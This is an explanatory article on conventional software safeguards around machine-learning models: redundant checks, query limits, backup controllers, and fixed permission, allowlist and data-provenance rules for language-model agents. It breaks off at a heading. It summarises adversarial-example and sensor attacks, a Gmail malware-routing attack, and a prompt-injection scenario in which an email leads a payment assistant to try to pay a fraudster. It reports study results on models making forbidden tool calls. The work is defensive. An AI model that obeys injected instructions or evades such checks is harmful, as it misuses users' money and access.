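# Conventional software safeguards around machine-learning components: redundant checks, query limits and the weaknesses they add

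## The software around a model and the attacks it can affect

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from training data instead of from rules written by a programmer. In a working product, ordinary software around the model receives the user's input, converts it into a form the model accepts, reads the output and acts on it. This software can also guard the model by rejecting malformed files, comparing the model's answer with a second source of evidence, counting each user's queries, or blocking an action regardless of the model's output. A conventional safeguard is any non-learned software or hardware that checks, limits or overrides a model in this way.

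Safeguards in the software around a component are older than machine learning. A cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong PINs is one example. Such safeguards matter for machine learning because people can deliberately fool models, and researchers have not found a good way to prevent this within the model itself. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, still lists building a model that resists such attacks and stays accurate as an open problem, twelve years after two research groups showed how to mount the attacks systematically.

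### One upload, step by step

Imagine a website where members post photographs and whose operator bans pictures that advertise guns. A photo-moderation service screens every upload, in six steps.

1. The web server receives the file together with the member's account name, network address and the time. Software here can require a login, refuse oversized files, count uploads and keep a record for later comparison.
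2. A decoding library turns the file into a grid of pixels and shrinks it to the size the model takes, say 224 by 224. Software can reject a file that does not decode cleanly. The model gets the shrunken copy and never the original.
3. The model computes a score between 0 and 1, its confidence that the picture advertises a gun. A separate check can run on the same upload, for instance a search of the caption for prices.
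4. A threshold turns the score into a label. Suppose that 0.9 and above means "banned", anything from 0.5 up to 0.9 means "unsure", and anything lower means "allowed". These are a few lines of ordinary code, and the operator can change the numbers without retraining anything.
5. Fixed rules combine the label with other facts. A picture from an account less than a day old might go to a human reviewer even when the label is "allowed".
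6. The service publishes, holds or blocks the picture and sends the member an answer. Software here controls how much the answer reveals: the score, the label alone, or nothing until the next day.

The service is invented, but its layout is common. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly depicts deployed systems as passing inputs through one or more models to reach a decision, which a person may accept or reject before it becomes an action.

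### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give the wrong answer. Lohn made one from a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown. A common image classifier labelled the original "castle" with 85.8 percent confidence. After a long series of tiny pixel changes that a person would struggle to notice, the same classifier labelled it "triceratops" with 99.9 percent confidence. Each version of the attack that Lohn tried took at most 20 lines of code and ran in about a second.

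The photo service's model gives each picture *x*, represented as a list of pixel values, a score *s(x)*, and the service publishes the picture if the score is below 0.5. The attacker wants a change *d* such that *s(x + d)* is below 0.5. Much of the research also requires that no pixel change by more than some small amount *e*, which keeps the change invisible. A gun seller does not need an invisible change, because the picture can look odd as long as buyers can still tell what is for sale. Cropping, blurring or pasting a sticker over part of the image could also work.

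### How an attacker finds one

An attacker with full access has a copy of the model, perhaps because the operator used a publicly released one or because somebody stole it. NIST calls this a white-box attack, and its definition also covers knowledge of the training data. The attacker can compute the gradient, which shows how much the score would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. The attack changes each pixel by a small step in the direction that lowers the score, brings any pixel that is now more than *e* from its starting value back within that limit, and repeats. The whole attack runs on the attacker's own computer.

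An attacker without a copy of the model can still learn from the service's answers. A query is one input sent to the model together with the answer the sender sees, and a black-box attack is one by somebody who can send queries but cannot look inside the model. If each answer includes a confidence score (score access), the attacker can estimate the gradient by repeatedly changing the picture a little, uploading it and noting whether the score fell. If the answer is only "allowed" or "banned" (label-only access), the attacker can start from a picture the service already allows and shift it in small random steps towards the gun advertisement, undoing any step that turns the answer to "banned". Both approaches work, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST.

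The remaining route is a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds or picks a surrogate model that behaves like the target, runs the gradient attack on it and uploads the result to the real service. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make some of the same mistakes. Lohn expects that the doctored picture of Healy Hall would have a good chance of fooling other classifiers too, though making them all answer "triceratops" would be harder. This difference helps anyone attacking a moderation service, who only needs the model to miss the gun, not to label it as a particular object. The attacker can train a surrogate on public data without contacting the target, or on the target's outputs, which requires sending it queries first.

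Real attackers may not use any of these methods. NIST describes a case from Apruzzese and colleagues that closely resembles the photo service. In a commercial detector of phishing pages, several models examine a page's image, and human analysts review whatever the models mark uncertain. Among 4,600 uncertain samples, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without computing anything. In network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) likewise reports no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to get past a detector, but it takes this point from work led by Apruzzese, so the two sources are hardly independent. The phishing sample also contains only pages about which the models were unsure, so an attack good enough to produce a confident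 wrong answer would never have reached the analysts. The sample therefore shows that crude attacks happen, but not how many refined ones happen alongside them.

### Which safeguards touch which route

Three kinds of safeguard are common. A redundant check tests the same upload with separate methods. A query limit caps how many inputs one user may send. Stateful detection compares each query with earlier ones to find the series of near-identical pictures that a black-box search produces.

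| Route | Redundant check | Query limit | Stateful detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access to the model | Can catch the finished picture | No effect on preparation | No effect on preparation |
| Black-box queries | Can catch the finished picture | Slows or stops the search | Can recognise the search |
| Transfer, surrogate built without queries | Can catch the finished picture | No effect on preparation | No effect on preparation |
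| Transfer, surrogate trained on the target's answers | Can catch the finished picture | Slows the collecting of answers | May recognise the collecting |

A query limit does not stop an attack that someone has prepared entirely offline and that works on the first upload. The attacker sends one query, just as an honest member posting a photograph would, and stateful detection has no earlier queries to compare it with. Only a check on the picture or the account could stop the attack, and even that may fail. An adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows of the safeguards and designs the attack around them, will look for a picture that gets past both the model and the check.

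The attack may not succeed at the first upload, however, because someone who has stolen the model may still not know the thresholds, the rule about new accounts or what the caption search looks for. If the first picture fails, the attacker has to try another, and the software can count these queries.

### Work factor

Few safeguards make an attack impossible, so security engineers consider its work factor, which is the time, money and skill it requires. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of comparing the work needed to get round a mechanism with the resources of the likely attacker. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing a guess every five seconds would need about 26 days without sleep to try them all, while a computer testing a million a second would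 need less than half a second.

If the photo service accepts 20 uploads a day from each account, a black-box search of 1,000 queries takes 50 days on one account. An attacker who has a copy of the model, or a good surrogate, can run the search on their own hardware, where the upload limit doesn't apply.

Saltzer and Schroeder also noted a limit to this principle. For many mechanisms, no one can calculate a work factor, because attackers wait for a hardware fault or look for a mistake in the code instead of trying every possibility, and no one can reliably say how long that will take. The estimate of 50 days above therefore applies to only one particular attack. An attacker who finds a way to open accounts in bulk, or a bug in the counter, needs much less time.

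### The case for safeguards outside the model

Lohn's primer first explains why models are hard to repair. A patch usually removes an ordinary software bug, but weaknesses in a trained model are closer to hardware flaws because they run through the whole model, and retraining it costs more than finding the next attack. Defences inside the model have a poor record too. NIST cites one research group that got past 13 published defences by designing an attack for each. Lohn concludes that defenders should assume attackers will succeed against some parts of a system and should arrange the rest so that one wrong answer does no great harm. For example, a car that misreads a doctored stop sign may still brake because its laser sensor has detected crossing traffic.

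Lohn reasons from examples here and did not test the argument on a working system. The argument also assumes that the parts fail separately. Lohn recognizes that this may not hold, since attackers can compromise several components or find a single point of failure that all of them share. Step 2 of the photo service is an obvious candidate. If the model and a second image check both work from the shrunken copy, a trick that exploits the shrinking affects both. Lohn also notes that a company that earns money from each use of its model will not be keen to limit the number of uses.

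*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reports more direct experience from attacks on deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. The team, from Microsoft and the University of Washington, had full access to the systems. Even with thorough knowledge of every software component and of the model's parameters and configuration, attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, whereas a laboratory attack on a bare model with full knowledge works almost at once. This fits the idea that the surrounding system adds obstacles, although the researchers did not measure each component's contribution separately.

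Evtimov and colleagues suggest that if attackers usually need several tries, a system should stop passing inputs to the model and stop revealing its responses after receiving several "wrong" inputs. They call such defences lockouts and ask for research into how much they increase the effort an attack takes. Lockouts suit some products better than others. On a phone that unlocks by face, an unfamiliar face is clearly a wrong input. In the photo service, the nearest equivalent is a blocked upload, but honest members also have uploads blocked, such as a collector's photo of antique pistols or a father's photo of a toy rifle. Somebody would have to choose a threshold for a lockout there, and the study offers no guidance on where to set it.

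Many of the exploited vulnerabilities lay in the programmed logic that combined several models' outputs, not in the models themselves. One model often processes another's output, so if the first fails to stop an invalid input, the second receives data unlike anything it was built to handle. Suppose the photo service used one model to cut out the main object in a picture and a second to judge the cut-out. If the first model found no object, it might produce an empty cut-out. The second would give this a score near zero, and the service would publish the advertisement. Making either model more accurate would not fix this flaw, but a programmer could fix it quickly by adding a rule for empty cut-outs.

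Defences outside the model can also be fixed faster than the model itself. Downstream code often depends on a model's scores following a familiar pattern, so replacing the model can break that code. The team saw known weaknesses persist for long periods as a result, and found it more workable to leave the model alone and surround it with defences that engineers could update quickly. However, they acknowledged that the methods for keeping invalid inputs away from models were more improvised and less robust than the models themselves, partly because for many products nobody can define what an invalid input is.

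The paper reports experience, with no count of attempts, no success rates and no comparison of a system with and without a lockout. "Seldom" might mean one time in three or one in a hundred, so a product team cannot use it to set a limit. The study does give a well-informed account of where to look, from people who had seen the inside of systems that outsiders only query. Microsoft has continued to mount mock attacks on its own products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on experience with more than 100 of them and describes such work as aiming to go beyond safety benchmarks for the model by imitating real attacks on end-to-end systems.

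Bruce Schneier, a security writer, thinks attackers are most likely to get in through the software around the model. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* he compares machine learning with cryptography, where attackers rarely break the mathematics because the surrounding code and computers are much easier to break. He expects most attacks on machine-learning systems to follow the same pattern. He grants that attackers have one reason to prefer the model, since sending it strange inputs is a permitted use of the service and much safer than breaking into the server. But an attack on the surrounding software can take very little effort. Someone who gains access to the photo service's settings can make every picture "allowed" by raising both of the thresholds in step 4 to values above 1, without altering any pictures or changing how accurately the model scores guns.

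## Adding independent checks beside the model

An operator who cannot make a model reliable can add a second source of evidence and write software that acts when it disagrees with the model. The operator first chooses what the check observes. In the photo service, the caption search uses text that the image model never receives, whereas a second image model would use the same pixels as the first. The check then needs a rule, such as "hold any picture whose caption contains a price", and someone has to decide how many honest sellers, such as people selling bicycles, the rule may inconvenience.

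The check also needs some authority. It can warn a person, who needs enough time to decide what to do. It can also veto an action or override it with a different one. A veto suits systems that can safely do nothing, such as one that leaves a photo unpublished or a language model's email unsent. A veto alone isn't enough for a moving car, because the car keeps moving after a check blocks the command "continue at 45 mph", and something has to tell it what to do next.

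### The altered stop sign

In Lohn's example, a car's vision model misreads a doctored stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Lohn suggests a laser or radar to detect crossing traffic, and a rule against crossing blind intersections at high speed. A stored map of stop sign locations could be another check.

| Check | What it observes | Rule | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | The car's position and the recorded signs | Stop wherever the map has a stop sign | The sign is new, or the position is wrong |
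| Radar | Distance and speed of nearby objects, from radio echoes | Brake if something is about to cross the car's path | A wall or a parked lorry hides the traffic |
| Junction rule | How much of the side road is in view | Slow to 10 mph if the view is short | The software does not register a junction |

Only the map check makes up for the missing sign. The radar check lets the car run the sign illegally when the crossing looks empty, and the junction rule doesn't make the car stop at all. But the junction rule makes the radar check far more useful by slowing the car. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, that is 33 metres at 45 mph (about 20 metres per second) and less than 2 metres at 10 mph. If a wall hides the side road until the car is 10 metres from the crossing, a car doing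 10 mph can stop for a lorry that appears there, even after half a second's delay, but one doing 45 mph cannot.

The sticker doesn't affect these checks because none of them uses the sign's appearance. But the junction rule probably gets the junction's location from the same map as the map rule, so an error in the car's position could disable two of the three checks. The map rule can also cause unnecessary stops in normal driving. If the council removes a stop sign and nobody updates the map, the car will stop in front of following traffic for no visible reason. An attacker might also provoke such stops on purpose.

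### A simple controller in reserve

Control engineers have a design, called Simplex, for replacing a bad command with a safe one. In a car, for example, a complex controller, which may include machine learning, drives most of the time, and a much simpler controller serves as a backup. The backup may only brake in a straight line, but engineers have proved that it keeps the car safe from any starting point within a known set of conditions. A small switching program checks many times a second whether the car is about to leave that set, and if so, switches to the backup while it can still keep the car safe.

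For an obstacle *d* metres ahead and a delay of *t* seconds before the brakes take effect, the switching program could hand over control as soon as *d* falls to *vt* + *v*²/2*a*. At 20 metres per second, with the same brakes and a half-second delay, that distance is 43 metres, plus any margin the engineers add. The proof holds however the complex controller behaves before then, and it doesn't require anyone to understand how that controller works.

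The proof depends on *d* being correct. If the distance comes from a model that has failed to detect the obstacle, the switching program will use the distance to something further away, and the simple controller will never take over. Simplex therefore protects against bad decisions only when the measurements are correct, so the measurements need their own checks.

A backup also has to be switched on to be useful. In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had built the car with its own automatic emergency braking, but the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, found that Uber disabled this braking whenever the automated system was driving. Two systems that both command the brakes may interfere with each other, which can be a reason to disable one. But disabling Volvo's system removed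 a check that a different company had designed and left the person in the driver's seat as the backup.

### What a shared cause does to the numbers

Suppose an attack fools a model 90 percent of the time and a separate check misses 5 percent of attacks. If the failures are independent, the model and the check both fail in 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5 percent of attacks.

Now suppose the model and the check share a weakness, for instance because both work from the same shrunken copy of a picture. This weakness defeats the check in 30 percent of the cases where the attack fools the model, and the check still misses 5 percent of the rest. Both now fail in 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05), or about 30 percent, of attacks. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or input defeats several safeguards at once.

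Reducing failures from the shared cause helps much more here than building a better check. Cutting the check's ordinary misses from 5 percent to 1 percent lowers the joint failure rate only from 30 percent to 28 percent. Halving failures from the shared cause, from 30 percent to 15 percent, lowers it to 17 percent.

Even these calculations understate the risk, because they treat the 30 percent miss rate as fixed, while an adaptive attacker will search for pictures that beat both safeguards. The miss rate the operator measured on ordinary attacks is then a poor guide to the attacker's chance of success, which depends on whether such pictures exist and how long they take to find.

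Evtimov and colleagues recommend combining unrelated kinds of input, since the attacker then has to satisfy several conditions with one object. They also suggest that software could treat an answer that keeps changing between video frames as a possible sign of attack, which would require no second sensor. In their video experiments, a physical adversarial object might produce nearly the answer the attacker wanted in one frame and lose its effect in another. They give no figures for how many attacks this check would catch, or how often rain or a passing lorry would trigger a false alarm.

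### Stop signs in a simulated car

Cars already contain software that can compensate for a model's mistakes, though nobody added it for security. An object detector, the model that locates and labels things in an image, processes one video frame at a time. A tracker then links the detections across frames, so the car doesn't lose track of a sign that the detector misses once. A planner decides whether to stop, and a controller operates the brakes.

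Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether doctored stop signs still worked after all these steps. They printed full-size signs using three published attack methods, filmed them with a phone on a real road at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and ran the footage through four detectors to measure the detection rate for each stretch of road. In a driving simulator, they then deleted the stop sign from a car's detector output to match those rates. The simulated car had a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and ordinary brake control, and drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times for each setting.

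The vehicle never ran the stop sign, even though the same attacks had hidden the sign from the detectors between 5 and 71 percent of the time, averaged over distance.

The team's measurements show why the 71 percent meant so little. It is an average over nine stretches of road. On the five furthest, the detector, an older model called YOLO v2, did not find the unaltered sign either, so the attack was scored as fully successful where the sign was too far away to detect. Between 10 and 15 metres, the detector found the doctored sign slightly more often than the clean one.

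Detection matters most just before the car has to brake. At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. Under one of the attacks, the newer YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90 percent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, which was more than enough for the tracker to follow it.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the whole vehicle. Earlier methods had prepared their stickers for all apparent sign sizes equally. A sign of width *L* at distance *D* has an apparent size *s* = *fL*/*D* in a camera of focal length *f*, so its apparent size grows slowly while the car is far away and quickly as the car gets close. At a steady speed, the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/*s*², and most frames contain a small sign. The researchers designed the new stickers for this distribution, focusing on distances between the last point where the car could brake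 and the furthest point where the detector could find the sign.

With both changes, the car ran the sign in about 70 percent of trials on average, though results varied with speed. Against YOLO v5, the new attack succeeded in all ten trials at 35 mph but in only one of ten at 25 mph, and that success required a further adjustment. A slower car can brake later, so the sticker has to keep working at close range, where the sign is large and hard to hide.

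The original result of zero violations was fragile. When the team reduced the car's braking from 6 to 3.4 m/s² at 35 mph, one of the unimproved attacks caused violations in 20 percent of runs with one tracker setting and 50 percent with another. Gentler braking lengthens the stopping distance from about 20 metres to 36, so the car has to detect the sign from further away. An engineer who softened the brakes for passenger comfort could therefore weaken a defence without knowing it existed. The result also did not hold for pedestrians. A simulated pedestrian wearing a printed shirt from an earlier study was hit in 47 percent of runs before any redesign and in 82 percent after it.

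All of these results come from simulations in which the attacker had full access to the detector. They show that a detector's error rate poorly predicts what the car will do, and can overstate or understate the effect on its driving.

### Stop signs and commercial cars

Attackers rarely have full access to a commercial car's software. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that researchers without this access used doctored signs to consistently mislead a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. It was unclear whether the attack would work on other cars.

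Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from brands popular in the United States. They used three published methods to make stickers that targeted two public detectors, hoping the effect would transfer to the cars. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph signs, including one that could recognise both. The team tested all 30 combinations of car, sign, detector and method, driving three times for each at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

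The attacks worked every time in two combinations, both involving stop-sign recognition on the same car, and never worked in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, whereas the papers that introduced these attacks had reported an average of 52 percent when moving them between research models.

The researchers suspected that the cars were storing the signs they had detected. To test this, they showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker would have dropped the sign after about three seconds.

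Storing signs is a simple check over time that helps against attacks that hide real signs, but not against those that fake them. To hide a sign, the attacker has to succeed on every stretch of the approach that is long enough for the car to record it, while a single success is enough to fake one. If an attack works with probability *x* on each of *m* independent stretches, hiding succeeds with probability *x*^*m* and faking with probability 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*. With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, the attacker hides a sign 3 percent of the time and fakes one 97 percent of the time. Applying this calculation to measured detection rates, Wang and colleagues estimated that one published attack method, transferred to unfamiliar detectors, would hide a stop sign 12 percent of the time and fake one 64 percent of the time.

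These estimates rely on the same kind of independence assumption as the 4.5 percent figure above. A sticker that works well on one stretch may also work on the next, and multiplying the probabilities would then make hiding a sign look harder than it is. The road tests also give only weak support to the idea that storing signs protected the cars. The one car that did not store signs resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled did store them. Wang and colleagues call storage a potential factor, which seems about right. The cars' detectors may instead have differed from the public ones in ways that kept the attacks from transferring.

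The tests also measured what appeared on the dashboard, not whether a car would brake, and they were run at 5 mph in bright sun, an easy setting for a camera. Even so, they make it doubtful that a sticker prepared on a public detector will work on an arbitrary car. An attacker who picks a particular car model and tests on it first has better odds.

A map could help with fake signs, because the car could ignore any sign not on the map. But the car would then also ignore temporary stop signs at roadworks. An engineer could instead let the map add signs but never remove them, which would protect against hidden signs but not against fake ones.

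### One object against two sensors

Many automated cars combine a camera with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Changing an object's colours with stickers hardly affects lidar, and researchers had not shown that firing a laser at the lidar unit could fool the camera's model. People therefore regarded the combination as a general defence, because the software could in principle rely on whichever sensor was still giving correct results.

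Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, fooled a camera model and a lidar model at once by changing an object's shape. Denting a traffic cone changes the light and shade in the camera image and also moves the points from which the laser pulses return. The team built a program that calculated both effects and their gradients for any set of dents, then used it to adjust the shape step by step until neither model detected the cone. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of both models.

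The researchers tested dented cones, benches and toy cars in 100 recorded road scenes, against four pairings of lidar and camera models from two open-source driving systems. They counted an attack as successful only if both models missed the object, because no rule for combining the two outputs could then recover it. The success rate was at least 91 percent for every object and pairing, and 100 percent for the cones. The dents moved each point on the surface by about 3 centimetres. Random dents of similar size worked only 8 percent of the time, so damage alone did not explain the effect.

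In simulation, a car running Apollo at 30 km/h hit the doctored cone in all 100 runs and stopped for a normal cone in all 100. In a physical test with a lidar unit on a real car, the lidar model detected a 3D-printed cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain box. The team then lost access to the car and tested both sensors together in the laboratory, using a small cone and a paper road. The attack worked at 18 of 20 positions. No physical test combined a full-size car, both sensors and a full-size cone, so the attack might fail in real road conditions, such as under street lighting.

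Even with that doubt, the study undermines the idea that two different sensors will fail separately. In the simulation, every input that defeated one sensor also defeated the other, because the attacker controlled the object both were measuring. Lohn's radar check is less vulnerable to this problem. The attacker alters a sign, but the radar detects other people's cars crossing the road, and the attacker would have to hide those too. When assessing a pair of checks, it is therefore more useful to identify what an attacker can alter, and which checks depend on it, than to count sensors.

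Changes to the models gave only modest protection. Smoothing the camera and lidar data reduced the attack's success rate for cones from 100 to 66 percent without harming normal detection, but Cao and colleagues warn that other researchers have already designed attacks that defeat smoothing. Retraining one camera model on doctored benches reduced the rate for benches to 69 percent. Cao and colleagues suggest adding radar, or cameras and lidar units with different viewpoints, but did not test either. Radar may also be vulnerable, because shape affects its echoes and a learned model usually interprets them. Automatic emergency braking could help as a last resort, though the team cites a 2019 report that the systems in popular cars failed to prevent a crash 60 percent of the time. Even if the car stops in time, the car behind may hit it.

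### When the model decides which checks run

Gmail scans attachments for malware in stages, because running every advanced scanner on every file would be too slow and expensive. It first checks quickly for known malicious files. Software then identifies each remaining file's type and sends it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. One of the programs that identify file types is Magika, a machine-learning model that Google also released publicly. Google credits Magika with sending 11 percent more files to its specialised scanners for malicious documents, so the model made the system better at handling ordinary files.

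Gmail's use of Magika to choose a scanner also gave attackers a way to avoid the right one. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the PDF scanner may never run. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues studied this weakness, with Gmail's permission, in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025). Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Because Gmail was using the public version, the researchers could compute on their own machines which bytes to change. They hid the changes in places that left the files working, such as the comments of a PDF or the file names inside a ZIP archive. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90 percent of cases across the seven formats they tested.

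To get malware through Gmail, the researchers had to fool Magika and also get past other checks, some of them very simple. They demonstrated the full attack only as a proof of concept, with a malicious PDF. Gmail refused any attachment whose name ended in ".exe", and it seemed to send anything ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output, so the researchers had to remove the ending from the file name. They also had to choose a file that common antivirus programs did not recognise, and alter it to mislead the older tools that identify files by fixed patterns. Gmail then delivered it to a second account they controlled.

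The rule about file names did not stop the attack, but as a side effect it added a step at which the attack could fail. A file without an extension may not open when the victim clicks on it, so the attacker might first have to persuade the victim to rename it. This file opened correctly without renaming on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux.

A different rule might have stopped the attack. Gmail could run every scanner on attachments with no recognised ending, or hold them back. It would take less computation to add one more file-type detector and send the file to the PDF scanner if any detector flagged it as a possible PDF. But the researchers had already misled both Magika and the pattern-based tools, so the new detector would need to check something that those changes did not affect. Opening the file in an isolated PDF reader might work, since the attacker needs the file to open as a PDF on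 the victim's computer.

Nasr and colleagues instead made Gmail's private model differ from the public one. They first retrained it from a new random starting point, which cut the success rate of attacks that altered 10 bytes from 90 percent to 35 percent when the attacker prepared the changes on a single substitute model. An attacker who trained many substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them regained most of the lost success rate. The researchers then added a secret key, a tool from conventional security. Before the private model reads a file, the software now scrambles the bytes with one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. The model learns to recognise file types in the scrambled form. More rounds would obscure the patterns for the model as well as for the attacker.

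An attacker who did not know the key, but trained 512 substitute models with other keys, had to change 50 bytes to succeed even 20 percent of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google now uses it. It fails if someone steals the key and the private model, and an attacker who can send Gmail enough test files may still get past it by watching which ones get through.

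## Setting fixed rules for what a language-model agent may do

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model use tools, such as ones that read email, search files or send money. It can therefore act on the messages it reads, whereas Gmail only scans and delivers them. At each turn, the model reads the conversation so far and either answers the user or requests a tool call. Ordinary software then runs the call and adds the result to the conversation. Because the model can't run calls itself, this software can refuse them.

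The software that enforces an agent's rules needs to be able to refuse the agent's requests because of prompt injection. In this attack, someone places text in material a language model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. The attacker can do this without a password or a software bug, for example by sending an email to an agent that reads email.

### Why the model cannot guard itself

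Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare prompt injection with an older attack on databases, in which people typed commands into forms that expected a name or an address. Programmers stopped this by fixing the structure of the command before adding the user's text, which works because database commands have a strict grammar. Ordinary language has no such grammar, so the model receives the user's request and the attacker's email as one stream of text. Training and filtering help, but researchers who tailored attacks to twelve published defences of this kind got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time, and attackers can keep trying. A second model that screens for injections has to read the same text and can be tricked the same way.

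Writing rules into a model's instructions does not reliably enforce them. *Prompts Don't Protect*, a 2026 study of tool access, gave three models an explicit list of the tools they could use and prohibited the rest. Up to 37 percent of adversarial attempts still led to a forbidden call. When software outside the model hid the forbidden tools and checked each call, the figure fell to zero. The design nearly guarantees this result, since a model can't use a tool that the software won't run, and that is the reason for putting the check outside the model.

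Fixed checks also need little computing time. *NOMOS* (2026) compares them with a design in which a model reviews every call that would change something. In 250 simulated airline conversations, the reviewing model ran 347 times and made the simulations take 74 percent longer, while a fixed check took microseconds.

### One payment, check by check

Suppose Maya runs a bakery and tells her assistant, "Pay the flour invoice that came this morning." The mill has sent a genuine invoice for £420. An attacker has also sent an email with the subject "Flour invoice", claiming that the mill's bank details have changed and telling the assistant to pay £950 to an account ending in 4471. The assistant treats the attacker's email as genuine and requests the £950 payment.

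The software starts with a permission check. In the software for running agents that *Agentao* (2026) describes, this check can allow the call, ask the user, or deny it. Some denials apply before any ordinary rule, so a broad permission elsewhere can't cancel them. If Maya had only asked for a summary of her inbox, the software could have denied all payments for that task, which would have stopped the attack. Because she asked for a payment, the call goes on to the next check.

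The software then checks whether the account is on a list of allowed recipients, which are the mill, the landlord and the electricity company. The account ending in 4471 isn't there, so the software blocks the payment. It has to compare account numbers rather than names, because the attacker can put the mill's name beside any number. Maya also has to add new suppliers on a screen that the assistant can't operate. Otherwise the attacker could use injected text to tell the assistant to add the account and then pay it.

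A spending cap limits the damage if the list fails. A cap of £500 per payment and £1,000 per day blocks the request for £950. If Maya only reads her bank statement on Fridays, an attacker who knows the cap could instead ask for £500 twice a day and take £7,000 in a week. The cap still lets Maya decide in advance how much she could lose before she notices the theft.

The last check is human approval, say for any payment above £200. This check depends heavily on what Maya sees on the screen. If the assistant writes the description, it may repeat the attacker's email and write "Flour invoice, the mill". The software should instead fill in the screen from the call itself, with the account number, the amount and a note that both came from an email.

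### Lists of what is allowed and what is forbidden

Maya's bank could have used a blocklist of accounts known to belong to fraudsters. She could then pay new suppliers without adding them first, but the bank would not block the account ending in 4471 until somebody had reported it, and the attacker can open another. An allowlist blocks payments to honest suppliers Maya has not yet added, but she will notice quickly and can add them. This is one reason Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975 that systems refuse access unless a rule grants it.

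Allowlists work best when each tool does one narrow thing. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) sorts programming agents into tiers. An agent that only reviews code can read and search files, one that writes documentation can also edit files in named folders, and one that deploys software can run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Shell commands can do almost anything, so allowing them removes much of the allowlist's benefit. For agents with shell access, the design adds prohibitions to the model's instructions, such as not changing certain settings, but these again work only if the model follows them.

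*Tether* (2026) illustrates why shell commands are hard to regulate. One of its rules forbids uploading a file that the agent has copied from a confidential list of servers. Software can track the copy directly if the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files. With a general shell, the software has only a line of text to check, and the same copy can be written in many ways, so the rule only approximates what its author wanted. Filters on command text can also have bugs.

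Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tested an allowlist against attacks hidden in tool descriptions. With OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the allowlist cut the success rate of the worst group of attacks from 87 to 16 percent, but the agent's refusal rate rose from 28 to 56 percent. With a smaller Qwen model, attack success fell from 33 percent to under 1 percent, and refusals rose only from 0.2 to 2.5 percent. How much an allowlist increases refusals therefore depends partly on how well the model handles being denied something by the software.

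### Rules about where data came from

All of Maya's rules so far check one action at a time by comparing the recipient and the amount with fixed values. They would accept a payment of £490 to the mill even if the attacker's email had supplied the amount. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes newer systems that also check where a value came from, how much of a budget remains, or what the agent did earlier. *AgentCap* (2026) applies the idea to banking. Its policy treats the user's instruction as trusted and free text in documents as untrusted, so it can permit a payment the user asked for and reject a recipient that a document supplied.

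The software does this by attaching labels to data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the labels used in FIDES, a Microsoft system. One part of the label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything made from several pieces of data is untrusted if any of them is. The other part lists who may read the data. If Maya, her accountant and the mill may read one file, and Maya, her accountant and the landlord may read another, then only Maya and her accountant may read a summary of both. In general, if two sources have permitted readers *S*₁ and *S*₂, data made from both may be read only by *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂, and the software sends it to a group *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂.

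A rule for Maya's payments might then say that neither the recipient nor the amount may come from untrusted data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, write almost exactly this rule in formal logic:

Always(send_money ⇒ not (recipient_tainted or amount_tainted))

"Tainted" means the value depends on an untrusted source. The rule stops the attacker, but it also blocks payment of the genuine invoice, because the mill's £420 arrived by email too. Maya could type the amount herself, which is safe but makes the assistant less useful. She could also relax the rule to allow an amount from an email if the recipient comes from her saved list and the payment is under the cap. An attacker could then make her overpay the mill by up to £80, but couldn't send the money anywhere else.

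### CaMeL, step by step

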